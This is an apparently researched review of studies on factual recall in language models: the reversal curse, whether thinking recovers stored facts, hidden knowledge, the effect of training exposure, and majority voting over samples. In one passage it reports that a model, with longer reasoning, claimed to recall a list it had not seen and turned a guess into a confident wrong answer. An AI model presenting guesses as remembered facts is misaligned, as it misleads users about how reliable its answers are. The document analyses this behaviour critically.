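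Frontier models show a milder form of the reversal curse. GPT-5 answered the direct question for 83.0% of the facts it encoded and the reverse question for 74.0%. The reverse questions lost this disadvantage in multiple choice, where GPT-5 chose the right option for 86.0% of the facts in the direct form and 90.7% in the reverse form. Of the other 12 models, eight also found reverse questions easier than direct ones in multiple choice, and four found them about equally hard. Calderon and colleagues infer that the models have learned the association in both directions and that the reversal curse is a failure of recall.

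Multiple choice can't establish that, because a model may pick the right option using only the forward association. If the question mentions the Boardwalk and "Oasis" is one of the options, the model can check whether Oasis leads to the Boardwalk without having a stored link from the Boardwalk to Oasis. The result could also mean that the wrong options were easier to reject in the reverse questions.

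Training experiments suggest that models can store the two directions of a fact separately. In *The Illusion of Latent Generalization*, Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry (2026) trained models on invented facts, such as who directed a fictional film. They gave most facts in both directions but held back the reverse form of some. Ordinary next-token training left accuracy on these reversed facts near 0%. Training models to fill in hidden parts of a sentence worked much better. On the facts about fictional celebrities, accuracy reached 86.4% for BERT-Large, an older model that reads text in both directions, and 45.0% for a 4-billion-parameter Gemma 3. But accuracy fell to 0% if the training never made the model predict the first entity, the one a reverse question asks for.

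The activations for a fact also stayed far from those for its reverse, even in the models that could answer both ways. A linear probe found no consistent transformation from one to the other, although a nonlinear one might exist. Coda-Forno and colleagues conclude that the models had learned two entries rather than one representation that works in both directions.

These models were small and the facts artificial, whereas a frontier model has probably read many real facts in both orders. Still, when GPT-5 completes the Oasis passage but cannot name the band when given the club, it may have stored the fact in only one direction. Calderon and colleagues count this as a recall failure because their framework treats the two directions as one fact.

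### What thinking recovers

Thinking helped most where recall without it was weakest. For GPT-5, it added 19 percentage points on reverse questions and 12 on direct ones, which reduced the accuracy gap between the two types from 9 points to 2. It also narrowed the recall gap between popular and rare facts from 24.9 points to 14.5.

Calderon and colleagues consider three explanations for such gains. Thinking might make answers more varied, so that a correct one turns up more often by chance. It might let the model infer the answer from other facts. Or it might generate text that helps the model recall a fact it has stored.

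To test the first explanation, they measured whether thinking makes a model reliably correct or only occasionally correct. If a model gives *k* correct answers out of *n*, they estimate its chance of being correct as p̂ = k/n. The probability that at least *m* answers would be correct in a new set of *n* is then

P(K ≥ m) = Σⱼ₌ₘⁿ C(n, j) p̂ʲ (1 − p̂)ⁿ⁻ʲ.

Suppose a model never names the Boardwalk when it answers without thinking, but names it in two of eight answers when it thinks first. If it thinks before another eight answers, the estimated chance that at least one is correct is 90%, and the estimated chance that at least seven are correct is 0.04%. Greater variety among the answers could make it likely that at least one is correct, but not that at least seven are.

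Most of the models trained to think before answering, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, improved on both measures, so variety cannot fully explain their improvement. The Gemma models, which had no such training and were only prompted to reason step by step, found correct answers more often but gave them less consistently. The benefit may therefore depend on that training, though the models also differ in size and other ways.

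Inference is harder to rule out. In the models trained to think, thinking recovered 40% to 65% of the facts that they encoded but could not recall directly, compared with at most about 20% of the facts they did not encode. (The paper also gives an upper figure of 15%, but its results for GPT-5-mini imply 19%.) We would expect this difference if thinking helps a model reach stored facts. But as Calderon and colleagues acknowledge, a model that has not stored a fact may also lack the related facts needed to infer the answer. The comparison is also imprecise for the best models, since Gemini 3 Pro left only about 40 of the facts unencoded.

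Their other argument is that WikiProfile questions need only one fact, so there is little to derive. This is more convincing for direct questions than for reverse ones. A model asked which band played its first gig at a particular club could list Manchester bands while thinking and check where each one first played. That would combine recall of stored facts with inference, and it would explain why thinking nearly removes the disadvantage of reverse questions.

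### How far to trust the encoding test

A model might complete the Oasis passage without having stored the fact, because the passage gives it a city, a year and a style of music. To guard against this, Calderon and colleagues instructed Gemini 2.5 Pro, which built the benchmark, to reject answers that a reader could guess from the text, such as "South Africa" for the location of an airline based in Johannesburg. Three further checks left only 12,031 of the 33,709 candidate answers. The ban on thinking in the encoding tasks also limits how much a model can work out. Gemma 3 1B encoded only 14% of the facts, so a model that knows little usually can't guess the answer from the passage.

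However, a stronger model may be better at guessing, and a passage can narrow the possibilities without making the answer obvious. Researchers could check this directly with passages that test facts made public after a model's training data ended. The model cannot have stored these facts, so the share of passages it completes correctly would show how often guessing succeeds.

The difference in difficulty between the two tests has a larger effect. A model counts as encoding a fact if it passes either of two tasks, but counts as knowing it only if it answers all four questions correctly. The encoding tasks, like the direct questions, also test only for the second entity. Without thinking, GPT-5 failed to recall 35% of the facts it encoded when all four questions counted, and 17% when only the two direct questions did. With thinking, the figures were 13% and 5%. So at least half of the measured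 recall problem comes from reverse questions, for which the benchmark has no encoding test.

The 0.5 threshold matters less, because the strongest models still encoded nearly all the facts when Calderon and colleagues raised it to 0.99. Grading errors are also unlikely to change the results, since a grader based on GPT-5 agreed with theirs on 98.2% of a sample of 4,160 responses. Faulty questions are a greater concern. The researchers manually reviewed the 237 facts with at least one question that four frontier models all failed, and removed 43. The remaining 194 make up about 9% of the benchmark. Any faults the reviewers missed would tend to count as recall failures, which are only 11% or 12% for the best models with thinking.

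A cue as short as one token can also help a model give an answer it otherwise misses. Sok, Yeom and colleagues (2026), in *On the Tip of the Tongue*, gave 16 open models the first token of the correct answer and let them finish it. On English questions whose answers had at least two tokens, this corrected between a fifth and a half of each model's errors. A random first token lowered accuracy.

Giving a model the correct first token reveals part of the answer, so Sok and colleagues do not treat an error corrected by this cue as proof that the model had encoded the fact. They also compared correct first tokens with incorrect ones that suited the same type of answer and that the model had rated equally likely. The models continued the correct ones more confidently, which is better evidence of stored knowledge. With reasoning and no cue, the models could also correct most of the errors that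 the cue corrected. But when the researchers searched over possible first characters without using the correct answer, accuracy improved little, because the models favored their own wrong beginnings.

### Facts outside well-known text

Calderon and colleagues chose Wikipedia because developers are likely to prioritize it in training data, so models are likely to have encoded its facts. For the same reason, their 95% to 98% figure doesn't apply to facts that appear in few documents.

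Pan, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Blind Men and the Elephant*, looked for less familiar facts in web pages that a standard quality filter would remove from training data. Their benchmark, ElephantBench, has 1,094 questions on which sources disagree. One question is about Mother Teresa's birth date, which sources give as 26 or 27 August 1910. Models answered without access to the sources. A response counts as complete if it contains every recorded answer, partial if it contains only some, and failed if it contains none or includes a wrong answer.

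| Model | Complete | Partial | Failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 52.4% | 45.3% | 2.4% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 50.4% | 47.4% | 2.2% |
| GPT-5.5 | 50.2% | 47.2% | 2.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 44.2% | 50.5% | 5.4% |
| Qwen3.5 2B | 1.7% | 17.0% | 81.4% |

The top three models, all newer than those in WikiProfile, gave at least one recorded answer and no wrong one on more than 97% of the questions. This suggests that frontier models store a good deal beyond the best-known text. But Pan and colleagues kept a question only if authoritative public sources, such as Wikipedia, supported both accounts. Many of the facts are therefore less obscure than the discarded pages they came from, and some concern well-known subjects such as Mother Teresa.

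A partial answer does not show that the missing account is absent from the model. ElephantBench does not test whether an account is stored, and a model may store both but give only the one it treats as correct. Pan and colleagues found two cases in which a model gave both accounts without reasoning, but with reasoning presented one as the consensus and omitted the other. On average, reasoning still helped the larger models, raising GPT-5.6 Sol's rate of complete answers by 14 points.

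How often each account appears online seems to matter. Pan and colleagues counted the documents supporting each account in their collection of web pages. When support for the less common account was one standard deviation higher, the share of complete answers was 15 points higher. More support for the more common account went with fewer failures and more partial answers. These are only correlations, because developers rarely disclose their training data, but they fit the idea that some accounts are too rare for a model to store or recall.

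### Hidden knowledge as recall that depends on context

Calderon and colleagues suggest that their results may explain what others have called hidden knowledge. If a probe finds a correct answer that the model doesn't give, the model may give it in a context closer to the text from which it learned the fact. The question would then be a poor cue for knowledge that ordinary text could elicit.

*Beyond Reasoning* (2026) also offers some support. It concludes that reinforcement learning can make a model recall facts reliably by rewarding correct answers that it previously gave only rarely. This method requires the model to sometimes produce the right answer, so it doesn't account for the cases in Gekhman and colleagues' experiment in which a probe ranked the correct answer first although the model had not given it in 1,000 attempts.

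Those cases could provide a decisive test. Researchers could take every question that a model failed 1,000 times and sort them by whether the probe ranked the correct answer first. For each fact, they would give the model a passage like those in its training data, cut off just before the answer. If Calderon and colleagues are right, the model should complete far more of the passages for facts the probe got right than for the others. The facts in both groups would need to be similarly popular, and the researchers would have to measure how often the model can guess the answer from the passage alone.

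If the model completed few passages in either group, context-dependent recall would be a poor explanation. The probe might then be detecting knowledge that no ordinary text brings out, or using superficial cues, such as whether a name sounds like an author's. Neither Gekhman and colleagues nor Calderon and colleagues ran this experiment.

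## What must happen in training before a fact can be recalled?

Training usually has to present a fact in more than one form before a model can reliably recall it. Experiments with texts about invented people show that a model can memorise a text and still be unable to answer questions about it. A model can't reliably give an arbitrary fact, such as a birthday, without having memorised it, but it can give facts it never memorised if it can work them out from others.

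### Biographies of invented people

It is hard to tell whether a model learned a real fact, such as Abraham Lincoln's birthplace, from a biography or from a quiz question that asked for it. Allen-Zhu and Li (2023), in *Physics of Language Models*, avoided this problem by inventing 100,000 people. They drew each person's birth date, birth city, university, major and employer at random, and added the city where the employer is based. They wrote a six-sentence biography of each person, choosing the wording of each sentence from about 50 templates. One biography begins "Anya Briar Forger was born on October 2, 1996."

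They trained small models, most with 124 million parameters, from scratch on the biographies, then fine-tuned them on questions about half of the people. They tested the models on the same six questions about the other half, such as "What major did Anya Briar Forger study?" Fine-tuning had already taught the models how to answer such questions, so an unfamiliar format couldn't explain a failure.

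When the training text contained only one biography of each person, the models failed to answer the questions. Allen-Zhu and Li report that a model can memorise the facts and still score 0%, whatever fine-tuning follows. Using a larger model or pretraining for longer did not solve the problem either. According to MBZUAI's *Physics of Language Models* (2023), the abstract of a talk on this work, this failure can occur even when the training loss on the biographies is zero, meaning the model predicts every word perfectly.

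Accuracy improved greatly when the researchers varied the text. They wrote several biographies of each person from different templates, shuffled the six sentences, and replaced "she" with the full name. Even translating the text into French can help.

Probes on the models' activations suggest that varied biographies help because they lead the model to connect a person's attributes to the name. In a single biography with a fixed order, the sentence about Anya's major always follows her birth date, home town and university. A model can learn to predict "Communications" from that combination of details without connecting it to her name. When the sentences appear in random order, the one about her major sometimes comes first, and the model must predict it from her name alone. Allen-Zhu and Li found that after varied training, a nearly linear probe could read a person's attributes from the activations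 at the name. Without variation, the information was spread over the other words of the biography, which are missing when a question gives only the name.

Mixing questions into pretraining itself can also make facts recallable, without several wordings of each biography. When the researchers did this with questions about half of the people, the models correctly answered 86.6% of the questions about the other half, even though they had seen only one biography of each person. With more natural biographies written by a Llama model, they answered 77.7% correctly. Answering questions during pretraining apparently teaches a model to attach facts to names, including the names of people it has never been asked about.

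Training on varied biographies of some people also raised accuracy on people with only one biography. Allen-Zhu and Li compare the first group to celebrities, whom many web texts describe. This effect may partly explain why real models can answer questions about obscure people at all.

A model trained on only one biography per person would pass Calderon and colleagues' test for encoding, because it can complete the original text, but it would fail their questions. The experiment shows how training can produce the recall failures they found in frontier models. It also suggests one way thinking could help. A model that can recite Anya's biography when given her name could write it out first and then take the answer from that text. This is only a conjecture about frontier models, which are far larger and learn from much messier text.

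Varied wording does not solve every recall problem. Allen-Zhu and Li (2025) tested inverse search, which asks for the person who has a given attribute. Accuracy was nearly 0% however they phrased the prompt, even for facts the models had stored perfectly. GPT-5 did much better on Calderon and colleagues' reverse questions, perhaps because many real facts appear on the web in both directions.

### Can a model give a fact it never memorised?

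Suppose someone asks for the birthday of a person about whom a model has learned nothing. If all 365 dates are equally likely and the model samples one at random, it has a 0.27% chance of being right. In 1,000 samples, the right date will appear at least once with probability

1 − (364/365)¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.94.

However, almost all the other dates will appear too. The most common one will probably appear eight or nine times by chance, and it is no more likely to be right than any other. Sampling gives the model no way to tell which date is correct, so its final choice still has a 0.27% chance of being right.

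Zhao, Hooi and Ng (2025), in *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning Models Is Not Effective for Knowledge-Intensive Tasks Yet*, turn this argument into a theorem. They define an arbitrary fact as one whose answer is equally likely to be any of m candidates and is independent of the answers to other questions. Let A be the correct answer, p̂ the trained model, T everything the model outputs while working on the question, and R the final answer. Once training is over, the model can affect R only through T, and T depends on A only through what training left in p̂. The dependence therefore runs in one direction,

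A → p̂ → T → R,

and a standard result, the data-processing inequality, gives

I(A; R) ≤ I(A; T) ≤ I(A; p̂).

Here I is mutual information, the amount that knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. Later steps can lose information about A but cannot add any. A second standard result, Fano's inequality, turns this limit into a minimum error rate:

P(R ≠ A) ≥ 1 − (I(A; p̂) + ln 2) / ln m.

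If the model has stored nothing about a birthday, I(A; p̂) is 0 and m is 365, so the error rate is at least 88%. This bound is loose, since direct calculation gives 99.7%, but it also applies when the model has partial information. For instance, if the model learned only the month, about 30 dates remain and the best possible accuracy is about 3%.

The theorem covers long chains of thought, repeated samples and any rule for combining them. It also covers token probabilities, because Zhao and colleagues count these as part of the output. The same reasoning extends to probes, because a model's activations depend only on its parameters and the prompt, and labelled answers about other people give no information about a birthday that is independent of theirs.

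The theorem is less informative about which real facts a model can't recover. It limits a model by the information in its parameters, so it rules out recovering a fact that left no trace there. But nobody can measure that information directly for a frontier model, and it includes faint traces that no known prompt can bring out. A model that keeps getting a fact wrong may therefore still hold a trace of it.

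Two kinds of question also fall outside the definition. The first kind has a likely answer that a model can often guess correctly, such as the nationality of someone called Giovanni Rossi. The second kind has an answer that follows from facts the model knows. For example, Zhao and colleagues asked in their experiments which Pink Floyd album came out in the year Pablo Picasso died. A model that knows he died in 1973, and knows when the band's albums came out, can find the answer without having read a sentence that links the two. Extra computation can help with such questions by combining facts the model already knows.

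### Why more thinking stops helping

Zhao and colleagues tested 14 reasoning models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, without search and with different amounts of thinking. They used questions from SimpleQA, FACTS Parametric (which reflects what people commonly want to know) and FRAMES (which often requires combining several facts). They told most models to answer only if they were sure.

Longer thinking barely improved accuracy for most models. OpenAI's o4-mini produced more than eight times as many thinking tokens at its highest setting as at its lowest, but its accuracy hardly changed on any of the three sets. GPT-5 gained 3 to 5 points on FRAMES when it moved from low to medium effort, and nothing more at high effort. The Gemini 2.5 models were the main exception, because the smallest thinking allowance often cut their reasoning short.

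Longer thinking led several models to answer more questions. On SimpleQA, the share of wrong answers rose by 9 percentage points for GPT-5 and by 25 for gpt-oss-20b, a smaller open model from OpenAI. For the smaller model, 95% of the new errors were on questions it had previously declined. Two other models made fewer errors with longer thinking, but mostly because they declined more questions. For one of them, Grok-3 mini, 93% of the errors avoided on SimpleQA became abstentions rather than correct answers.

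gpt-oss-20b's reasoning on one question shows how a guess can become an answer. The model was asked when the computer scientist John Mylopoulos became a fellow of AAAI, an AI society. The correct year is 1993. With little reasoning, the model considered 2012 and then declined to answer. With more, it suggested 2005, wrote that it recalled seeing his name on a list for that year, and eventually answered 2005. The two different wrong years suggest that the model had little information about the date, and the extra text only made one guess look better supported.

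Calderon and colleagues, who found that thinking recovers many facts, compared thinking with no thinking, whereas Zhao and colleagues' main experiments compared more thinking with less. This difference may explain why their results seem to conflict. When Zhao and colleagues also tested models with thinking off or at its minimum, they found that thinking produced large gains for some models. The table gives their SimpleQA results in percentages. The last two columns, calculated from their figures, give the share of attempted questions that each model got right.

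| Model | Correct, off | Correct, on | Wrong, off | Wrong, on | Attempts right, off | Attempts right, on |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 20.1 | 41.4 | 24.5 | 14.9 | 45 | 74 |
| GPT-5 mini | 15.0 | 22.1 | 82.4 | 40.6 | 15 | 35 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 12.6 | 22.4 | 29.1 | 48.1 | 30 | 32 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 23.0 | 25.9 | 37.5 | 46.3 | 38 | 36 |
| Qwen3 14B | 4.0 | 3.4 | 48.6 | 33.1 | 8 | 9 |

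With thinking, GPT-5 attempted more questions and answered a much larger share of them correctly, as we would expect if thinking improved its recall. Gemini 2.5 Flash gave nearly twice as many correct answers, but it also attempted far more questions, and its success rate on those hardly changed. The additional questions were presumably harder, so its recall may have improved somewhat. Qwen3 14B gained nothing, probably because it had stored few of the answers.

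GPT-5's improvement took an average of only 477 thinking tokens. The simplest explanation for both sets of results is that a short stretch of thinking is enough to recall most of the stored facts that thinking can help recall, so thinking for longer adds little. Some of the remaining facts may still be stored in the model, because in Calderon and colleagues' tests, GPT-5 could complete the passages for some facts that it failed to recall even with thinking.

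In another test, Zhao and colleagues had GPT-5 mini answer difficult research questions with and without a search tool. With search, more thinking raised accuracy from 41.2% to 53.0% and halved the share of wrong answers. Without search, nearly 20 times as much thinking left accuracy unchanged and raised the share of wrong answers by more than 10 percentage points.

### How often a fact must appear

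In 2023, Kandpal and colleagues found that language models answer factual questions more accurately when more training documents mention both the subject of the question and its answer. They concluded that models struggle to learn facts that few documents mention, though the models they tested were much weaker than current ones.

The number of facts that appear only once in the training data can be used to estimate how often new statements will contain facts the model has never seen. Suppose a training set contains 1,000 statements of people's birthdays, and 200 of them are the only mention of that person's birthday. If we remove a statement at random, there is a 20% chance that the other 999 don't include that person's birthday. A new statement from the same source is in nearly the same position relative to the full set, so about 20% of new statements will be about people whose birthdays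 the model has never seen. A model that always names a date will get 364 in 365 of these wrong, so its error rate on new statements will be at least 19.9%, however well it has memorised the training set.

Kalai and Vempala proved a bound of this kind in 2024, and Kalai and colleagues extended it to questions and answers in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*. The original result applies to a model that generates text freely, and it requires the model to be calibrated, since an uncalibrated model could avoid errors by repeating a few safe facts. A model that declines to answer when it doesn't know can also have an error rate below the bound.

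In this result, the facts seen once serve only to estimate the number never seen. The argument would hold even if the model had memorised every fact it saw once, so it does not imply that models fail to learn such facts. Whether a single exposure is enough is a separate, empirical question.

Ye, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *LUMOS*, studied this question using OLMo 2, a family of open models whose training data are public. They searched the data for the names of people, places and other entities, and selected one group whose names appeared frequently and another whose names appeared exactly once. Another language model then wrote a four-option question from a passage about each entity. For comparison, Ye and colleagues also asked about events after the models' release, using questions from the news quiz RealTime QA and from Wikipedia's coverage of current events.

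The table shows how often the 7-billion- and 32-billion-parameter models chose the right option, and how often a classifier trained on their activations did. The classifier scores each option and picks the one with the highest score. Chance accuracy is 25%.

| Questions about | 7B model | 7B classifier | 32B model | 32B classifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frequent entities | 86.5% | 90.8% | 92.2% | 93.0% |
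| Entities seen once | 53.6% | 75.7% | 68.2% | 79.4% |
| Later events, RealTime QA | 24.6% | 37.6% | 41.8% | 45.6% |
| Later events, Wikipedia | 47.5% | 67.1% | 60.5% | 75.0% |

Frequency clearly matters. A model may also retain something usable from a single mention, since both models did far better than chance on entities seen once. But in the last row, the 32-billion-parameter model got 60.5% of the Wikipedia questions right even though they were about events that happened after it was trained. It must have answered many of them from general knowledge or by rejecting implausible options. Its 68.2% on entities seen once is only about 8 points higher, so much of that score may not be recall either. The gap is 26 points when the comparison is with the news quiz, but the sets differ too much in difficulty to show how much a single exposure contributes.

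The results for later events also weaken Ye and colleagues' main claim, that the models encode rare facts but fail to express them. The classifier beat the 7-billion-parameter model by 22 points on entities seen once and by almost 20 on Wikipedia's later events. For the larger model, the gap was wider on the later events than on the rare entities. Stored facts cannot explain the classifier's advantage on events that had not yet happened when the models were trained. The researchers trained the classifier on labelled examples, and it may be better at spotting plausible options.

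Their headline comparison is between 84% for what the smaller model encodes about rare entities and 54% for what it expresses. The 84% is the average score that a different probe gave to correct answers, while the 54% is the share of answers that were correct. The comparison is misleading because a probe that gave every answer a score of 0.84, right or wrong, would also produce the 84%.

Ye and colleagues' main analysis used questions about a different set of later events, excluding any that at least one of the models could answer without being shown options. This avoids counting lucky guesses and leaked facts as signs of knowledge, but it also selects questions on which the models do badly, so the table uses the unfiltered questions. In one case, the filter oddly raised the smaller model's score, from 24.6% to 33.9% on RealTime QA, which is another reason not to rely on the exact figures.

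Ye and colleagues also tested whether models judge their own answers better on material they have seen. The 32-billion-parameter model correctly judged whether its answers were right 83.8% of the time on academic topics from the training data, but only about 54% of the time on the filtered later events. Its answers on the academic topics were right 83.0% of the time, so it could have scored almost as well by calling every answer correct. On entities seen once, calling every answer correct would have scored 68.2%, slightly above the model's 67.0%. The researchers take the 83.8% as evidence of real self-knowledge, but acknowledge that they did not account for the balance between correct and incorrect answers.

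### Teaching facts after pretraining

If pretraining left a fact out, developers can try to add it by fine-tuning. Before the study on hidden knowledge, Gekhman and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned a model on a mix of questions, some with answers it already knew and some with answers that were new to it. The model learned the new answers much more slowly. As it learned them, it became more likely to answer other questions incorrectly, including ones about facts it had known before.

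One plausible explanation is that training on unfamiliar answers teaches the model a general habit of guessing as well as the facts, because it rewards answers the model could only have guessed. Gekhman and colleagues found that most of the harm came late in training, when the model had begun to fit the new examples, and that stopping early reduced it. Fine-tuning thus seems better suited to teaching a model to use what it knows than to adding knowledge.

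In the biography experiments, fine-tuning on questions worked only when pretraining had attached the facts to people's names. Allen-Zhu and Li therefore recommend rewriting rare but important texts in several ways before pretraining, and including questions and answers in the pretraining data. A small model can do the rewriting because it only has to rephrase the facts it is given.

Even after a developer successfully teaches a model a fact, the model may not be able to recall it for every kind of question. Coda-Forno and colleagues showed this in their experiments with reversed questions.

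### What pretraining leaves unlearned

A model may fail to learn much of what its training text contains. To measure how much, Fang, Voice and colleagues (2025), in *Reusing Pre-Training Data at Test Time Is a Compute Multiplier*, pretrained five models with 6.4 to 77.8 billion parameters on public data, mostly web pages. For each test question, they then searched the same datasets for relevant documents and added these to the prompt.

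On MMLU, this raised the smallest model's accuracy from 48.7% to 60.6%. The full datasets contained documents that this model had not seen in pretraining, but using only the exact text it had seen still gave 58.6%, so most of the gain came from text it had already trained on. Fang and colleagues estimate that the smallest model would have needed 5.3 times as much pretraining compute to do as well without the documents. The largest model would have needed 2.9 times as much, which suggests that larger models already get more of the available benefit from pretraining.

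Recovering forgotten facts accounts for only part of this benefit. The documents helped more on science and engineering questions than on the humanities, although one might expect the opposite if they only supplied facts. Fang and colleagues suggest that the extra text may also help the model process a question. Copies of test questions in the data explain little of the MMLU result, since accuracy was similar after the researchers removed documents that overlapped with the test.

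SimpleQA is a better test of factual recall, and the effect there was much larger. Llama 3.1 8B answered 1.5% of the questions correctly without documents and 74.0% with them. Meta has not disclosed exactly what this model was trained on, so some of the documents may have been new to it. The smallest of Fang and colleagues' own models got 33.9% right with documents taken only from its training data, so that data must have contained the answers to roughly a third of these difficult questions.

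Lack of storage space is probably not the main reason small models miss so much. Another paper in Allen-Zhu and Li's series, *Physics of Language Models* (2024), estimates that models can store about 2 bits of factual knowledge per parameter. A birthday takes about 8.5 bits to specify, so it would need little more than four parameters. A model with 7 billion parameters could hold 14 billion bits, which the paper estimates is more than English Wikipedia and textbooks contain. But models also have to learn from a vast amount of other text, and the quality of that text affects how much they store. Marking each document with its source, such as wikipedia.org, significantly increased the models' capacity for knowledge, apparently because they learned which sources were worth memorising.

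Retrieval alone cannot show whether Llama had stored the answers to the questions it missed. The retrieved documents supply the answers, so they would help a model that never learned a fact as well as one that learned it but couldn't recall it. Calderon and colleagues' passages can distinguish these cases because they stop just before the answer.

Some facts never reach a model because of how developers prepare the data. Fang and colleagues found that common versions of Wikipedia often leave out tables, bullet points and the boxes that summarise an article. When Llama retrieved from one such version, it answered 55.4% of the SimpleQA questions correctly. A newer, more complete version raised this to 69.0%, and adding the other web pages used as sources for SimpleQA raised it to 85.2%. Only a small fraction of those pages appear in Common Crawl, a public archive of the web that many developers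 use for training data.

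## What does asking the same question many times recover?

Asking a model the same factual question many times recovers few answers that a single greedy reply would miss. In their experiment on hidden knowledge, Gekhman and colleagues sampled 1,000 answers to each question from three open models. Taking the most common answer gave an average accuracy of 22.0%, compared with 21.2% for greedy decoding. Repeated sampling works only if the correct answer appears among the samples and is then selected. The correct answer never appeared for 56% of the questions, and for another 22% it appeared but was not the most common.

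### How likely the correct answer is to appear

If a model gives the correct answer with probability p each time, the chance that it appears at least once in n independent samples is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

If each sample has a 0.001 chance of being correct, 1,000 samples have a 63% chance of including the correct answer. If each has a 0.0001 chance, 1,000 samples have only about a 10% chance, and reaching 50% takes nearly 7,000. The returns also diminish quickly. On questions about who wrote a book, the last 200 of Mistral's 1,000 samples raised the combined probability of the answers it had given by only 0.003.

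The share of questions for which at least one of k samples is correct is called *coverage*, or pass@k. If c of the K answers sampled for a question are correct, the usual estimate for that question is

pass@k = 1 − C(K − c, k) / C(K, k),

where C(K, k) is the number of ways to choose k of the K samples. With two correct answers among ten, for example, a random choice of three includes a correct one with probability 1 − 56/120, or 53%. Averaging over the questions gives the coverage.

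Coverage usually keeps rising slowly with more samples because questions differ in difficulty. Suppose p is 0.5 for half the questions on a test, 0.01 for a quarter and 0.0001 for the rest. Coverage is then 52% with 10 samples, 66% with 100, 77% with 1,000 and 91% with 10,000. *A Simple Model of Inference Scaling Laws* (2024) attributes such curves to a mix of easy and difficult problems. *Large Language Monkeys* (2024) found that models in the same family have similarly shaped curves, so each must multiply its samples by roughly the same factor to get from one level of coverage to another.

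In *SSRL*, Fan, Zhang and colleagues (2025) measured coverage on questions that people would normally answer with a search engine. They told Llama and Qwen models to write search queries and then make up the results, using only what the models had learned in training. With 1,024 samples, Llama 3.1 8B reached 81.2% coverage on TriviaQA, almost the same as the 81.4% of the 70-billion-parameter version. On BrowseComp, a set of questions about obscure information on the web, it exceeded the 10% scored by OpenAI's o1.

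Fan and colleagues take this as evidence that the models hold substantial knowledge. But a lucky guess, such as the right birthday among 1,000 random dates, counts fully toward coverage. High coverage after a thousand attempts is therefore weak evidence that a small model knows nearly as much as a large one.

### What a vote converges on

The simplest way to choose among sampled answers is a vote, in which the most common answer wins. As the number of samples grows, the winner becomes almost certain to be the model's most probable answer, whether or not it is correct. An answer doesn't need a majority to win. If a model gives the correct answer 30% of the time and no wrong answer more than 10% of the time, the correct answer wins a vote among 100 samples more than 99% of the time.

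If one wrong answer instead has a probability of 45%, voting lowers accuracy. A single sample is right 30% of the time, but a vote among 40 samples is right only about 13% of the time, and a vote among 100 about 4%. *When Self-Consistency Backfires* (2026) reports that this "backfire" affects most hard science problems for small models. More samples consistently improve accuracy only when the correct answer is already the most probable one, although *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) states that they always do.

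As samples are added, the accuracy of voting on a test approaches the share of questions for which the model's most probable answer is correct. The accuracy of a single random sample is the average of p, the probability of the correct answer. Voting is therefore more accurate than a single sample on questions where the correct answer is the most probable but has less than 100% of the probability, and less accurate where the correct answer has some probability but a wrong answer has more.

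### Choosing among 1,000 answers

Gekhman and colleagues compared several ways of choosing among the sampled answers. The table gives accuracy in percentages.

| How the answer is chosen | Llama 3 8B | Mistral 7B | Gemma 2 9B | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One random sample | 16.4 | 12.3 | 11.3 | 13.3 |
| Greedy decoding | 22.1 | 18.8 | 22.7 | 21.2 |
| Majority vote | 23.7 | 19.7 | 22.6 | 22.0 |
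| Highest token probability | 23.6 | 20.0 | 23.2 | 22.3 |
| Probe | 25.4 | 22.0 | 23.7 | 23.7 |
| Perfect selector | 44.2 | 38.9 | 49.8 | 44.3 |
| Probe, with correct answer added | 34.5 | 33.9 | 27.6 | 32.0 |

Voting beats a random sample by 8.7 points but greedy decoding by only 0.8, so most of its benefit comes from removing the noise that sampling adds. Choosing the answer with the highest token probability gives nearly the same result, as expected, because an answer's frequency in 1,000 samples estimates its probability. Both methods do slightly better than greedy decoding on average because greedy decoding starts with the most probable first token, which may not begin the most probable complete answer.

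The probe scores 1.4 points higher than token probability, so the activations help pick out correct answers that the model gives but doesn't favour. The gain is small for a method that needs 1,000 samples and a set of labelled questions. Most of the gain comes from Llama and Mistral, and on Gemma the probe beats greedy decoding by only one point.

A perfect selector would choose a correct answer whenever the samples contain one, so its score equals the coverage. The probe scores 20.6 points lower because, on that share of questions, the model produced a correct answer but the probe chose a wrong one. Gekhman and colleagues point out that some of these correct answers may be guesses, for which a perfect selector still gets credit, so the gap may overstate how much knowledge a better selection method could recover.

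Gemma's results suggest that luck matters. Gemma has the highest coverage of the three models but the lowest accuracy for a single random sample, so its answers are more scattered and have more chances to include the right one by accident. One could estimate the effect of luck by checking how often the samples for one musician include the record label of another musician chosen at random from the same test.

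For the last row of the table, the researchers added the correct answer by hand wherever the model had not produced it, and again took the answer the probe scored highest. Accuracy rose by 8.3 points. This is close to the 9% of questions described earlier, where the probe ranked the correct answer first although the model had never given one. Recovering these answers would require a different way of generating candidates.

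### Why voting helps more with reasoning

Voting became popular because it worked well on reasoning problems, where it is called self-consistency. *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models* (2022) had models write out their reasoning 40 times for each problem and took the most common final answer. This beat a single greedy chain of reasoning on arithmetic for all four models tested. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* reports that accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic problems, rose from 56.5% to 74.4% for PaLM 540B, a large Google model of the time.

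Reasoning problems suit voting because many chains of reasoning can lead to the same answer. If r is a chain of reasoning and a is a final answer to the question q, the probability of the answer is a sum over all the chains:

P(a|q) = Σᵣ P(r|q) P(a|q, r).

Greedy decoding follows only one chain of reasoning. Suppose the most probable chain has a probability of 10% and ends in the wrong answer, 20, while ten other chains have a probability of 4% each and all end in the correct answer, 18. Greedy decoding might return 20, but 18 has a total probability of 40% and would win a vote among many sampled answers.

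When a model answers a factual question directly, there are no reasoning chains to sum over. The answer is a short name, and greedy decoding usually finds the most probable one without voting. Errors also tend to be less scattered than in arithmetic, where different mistakes produce different wrong numbers. A strong association can lead most samples to the same wrong answer, as it did with BMW on the question about the Volvo B58.

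Fan and colleagues' results suggest that reasoning does not remove this second difficulty. Their models reasoned before each answer, yet voting among more samples helped only marginally, even as coverage kept rising. Fan and colleagues suggest that the same wrong answers recur across samples. Their voting results are only indirect evidence about simple recall, because they are averages over six benchmarks, four of which require combining several facts.

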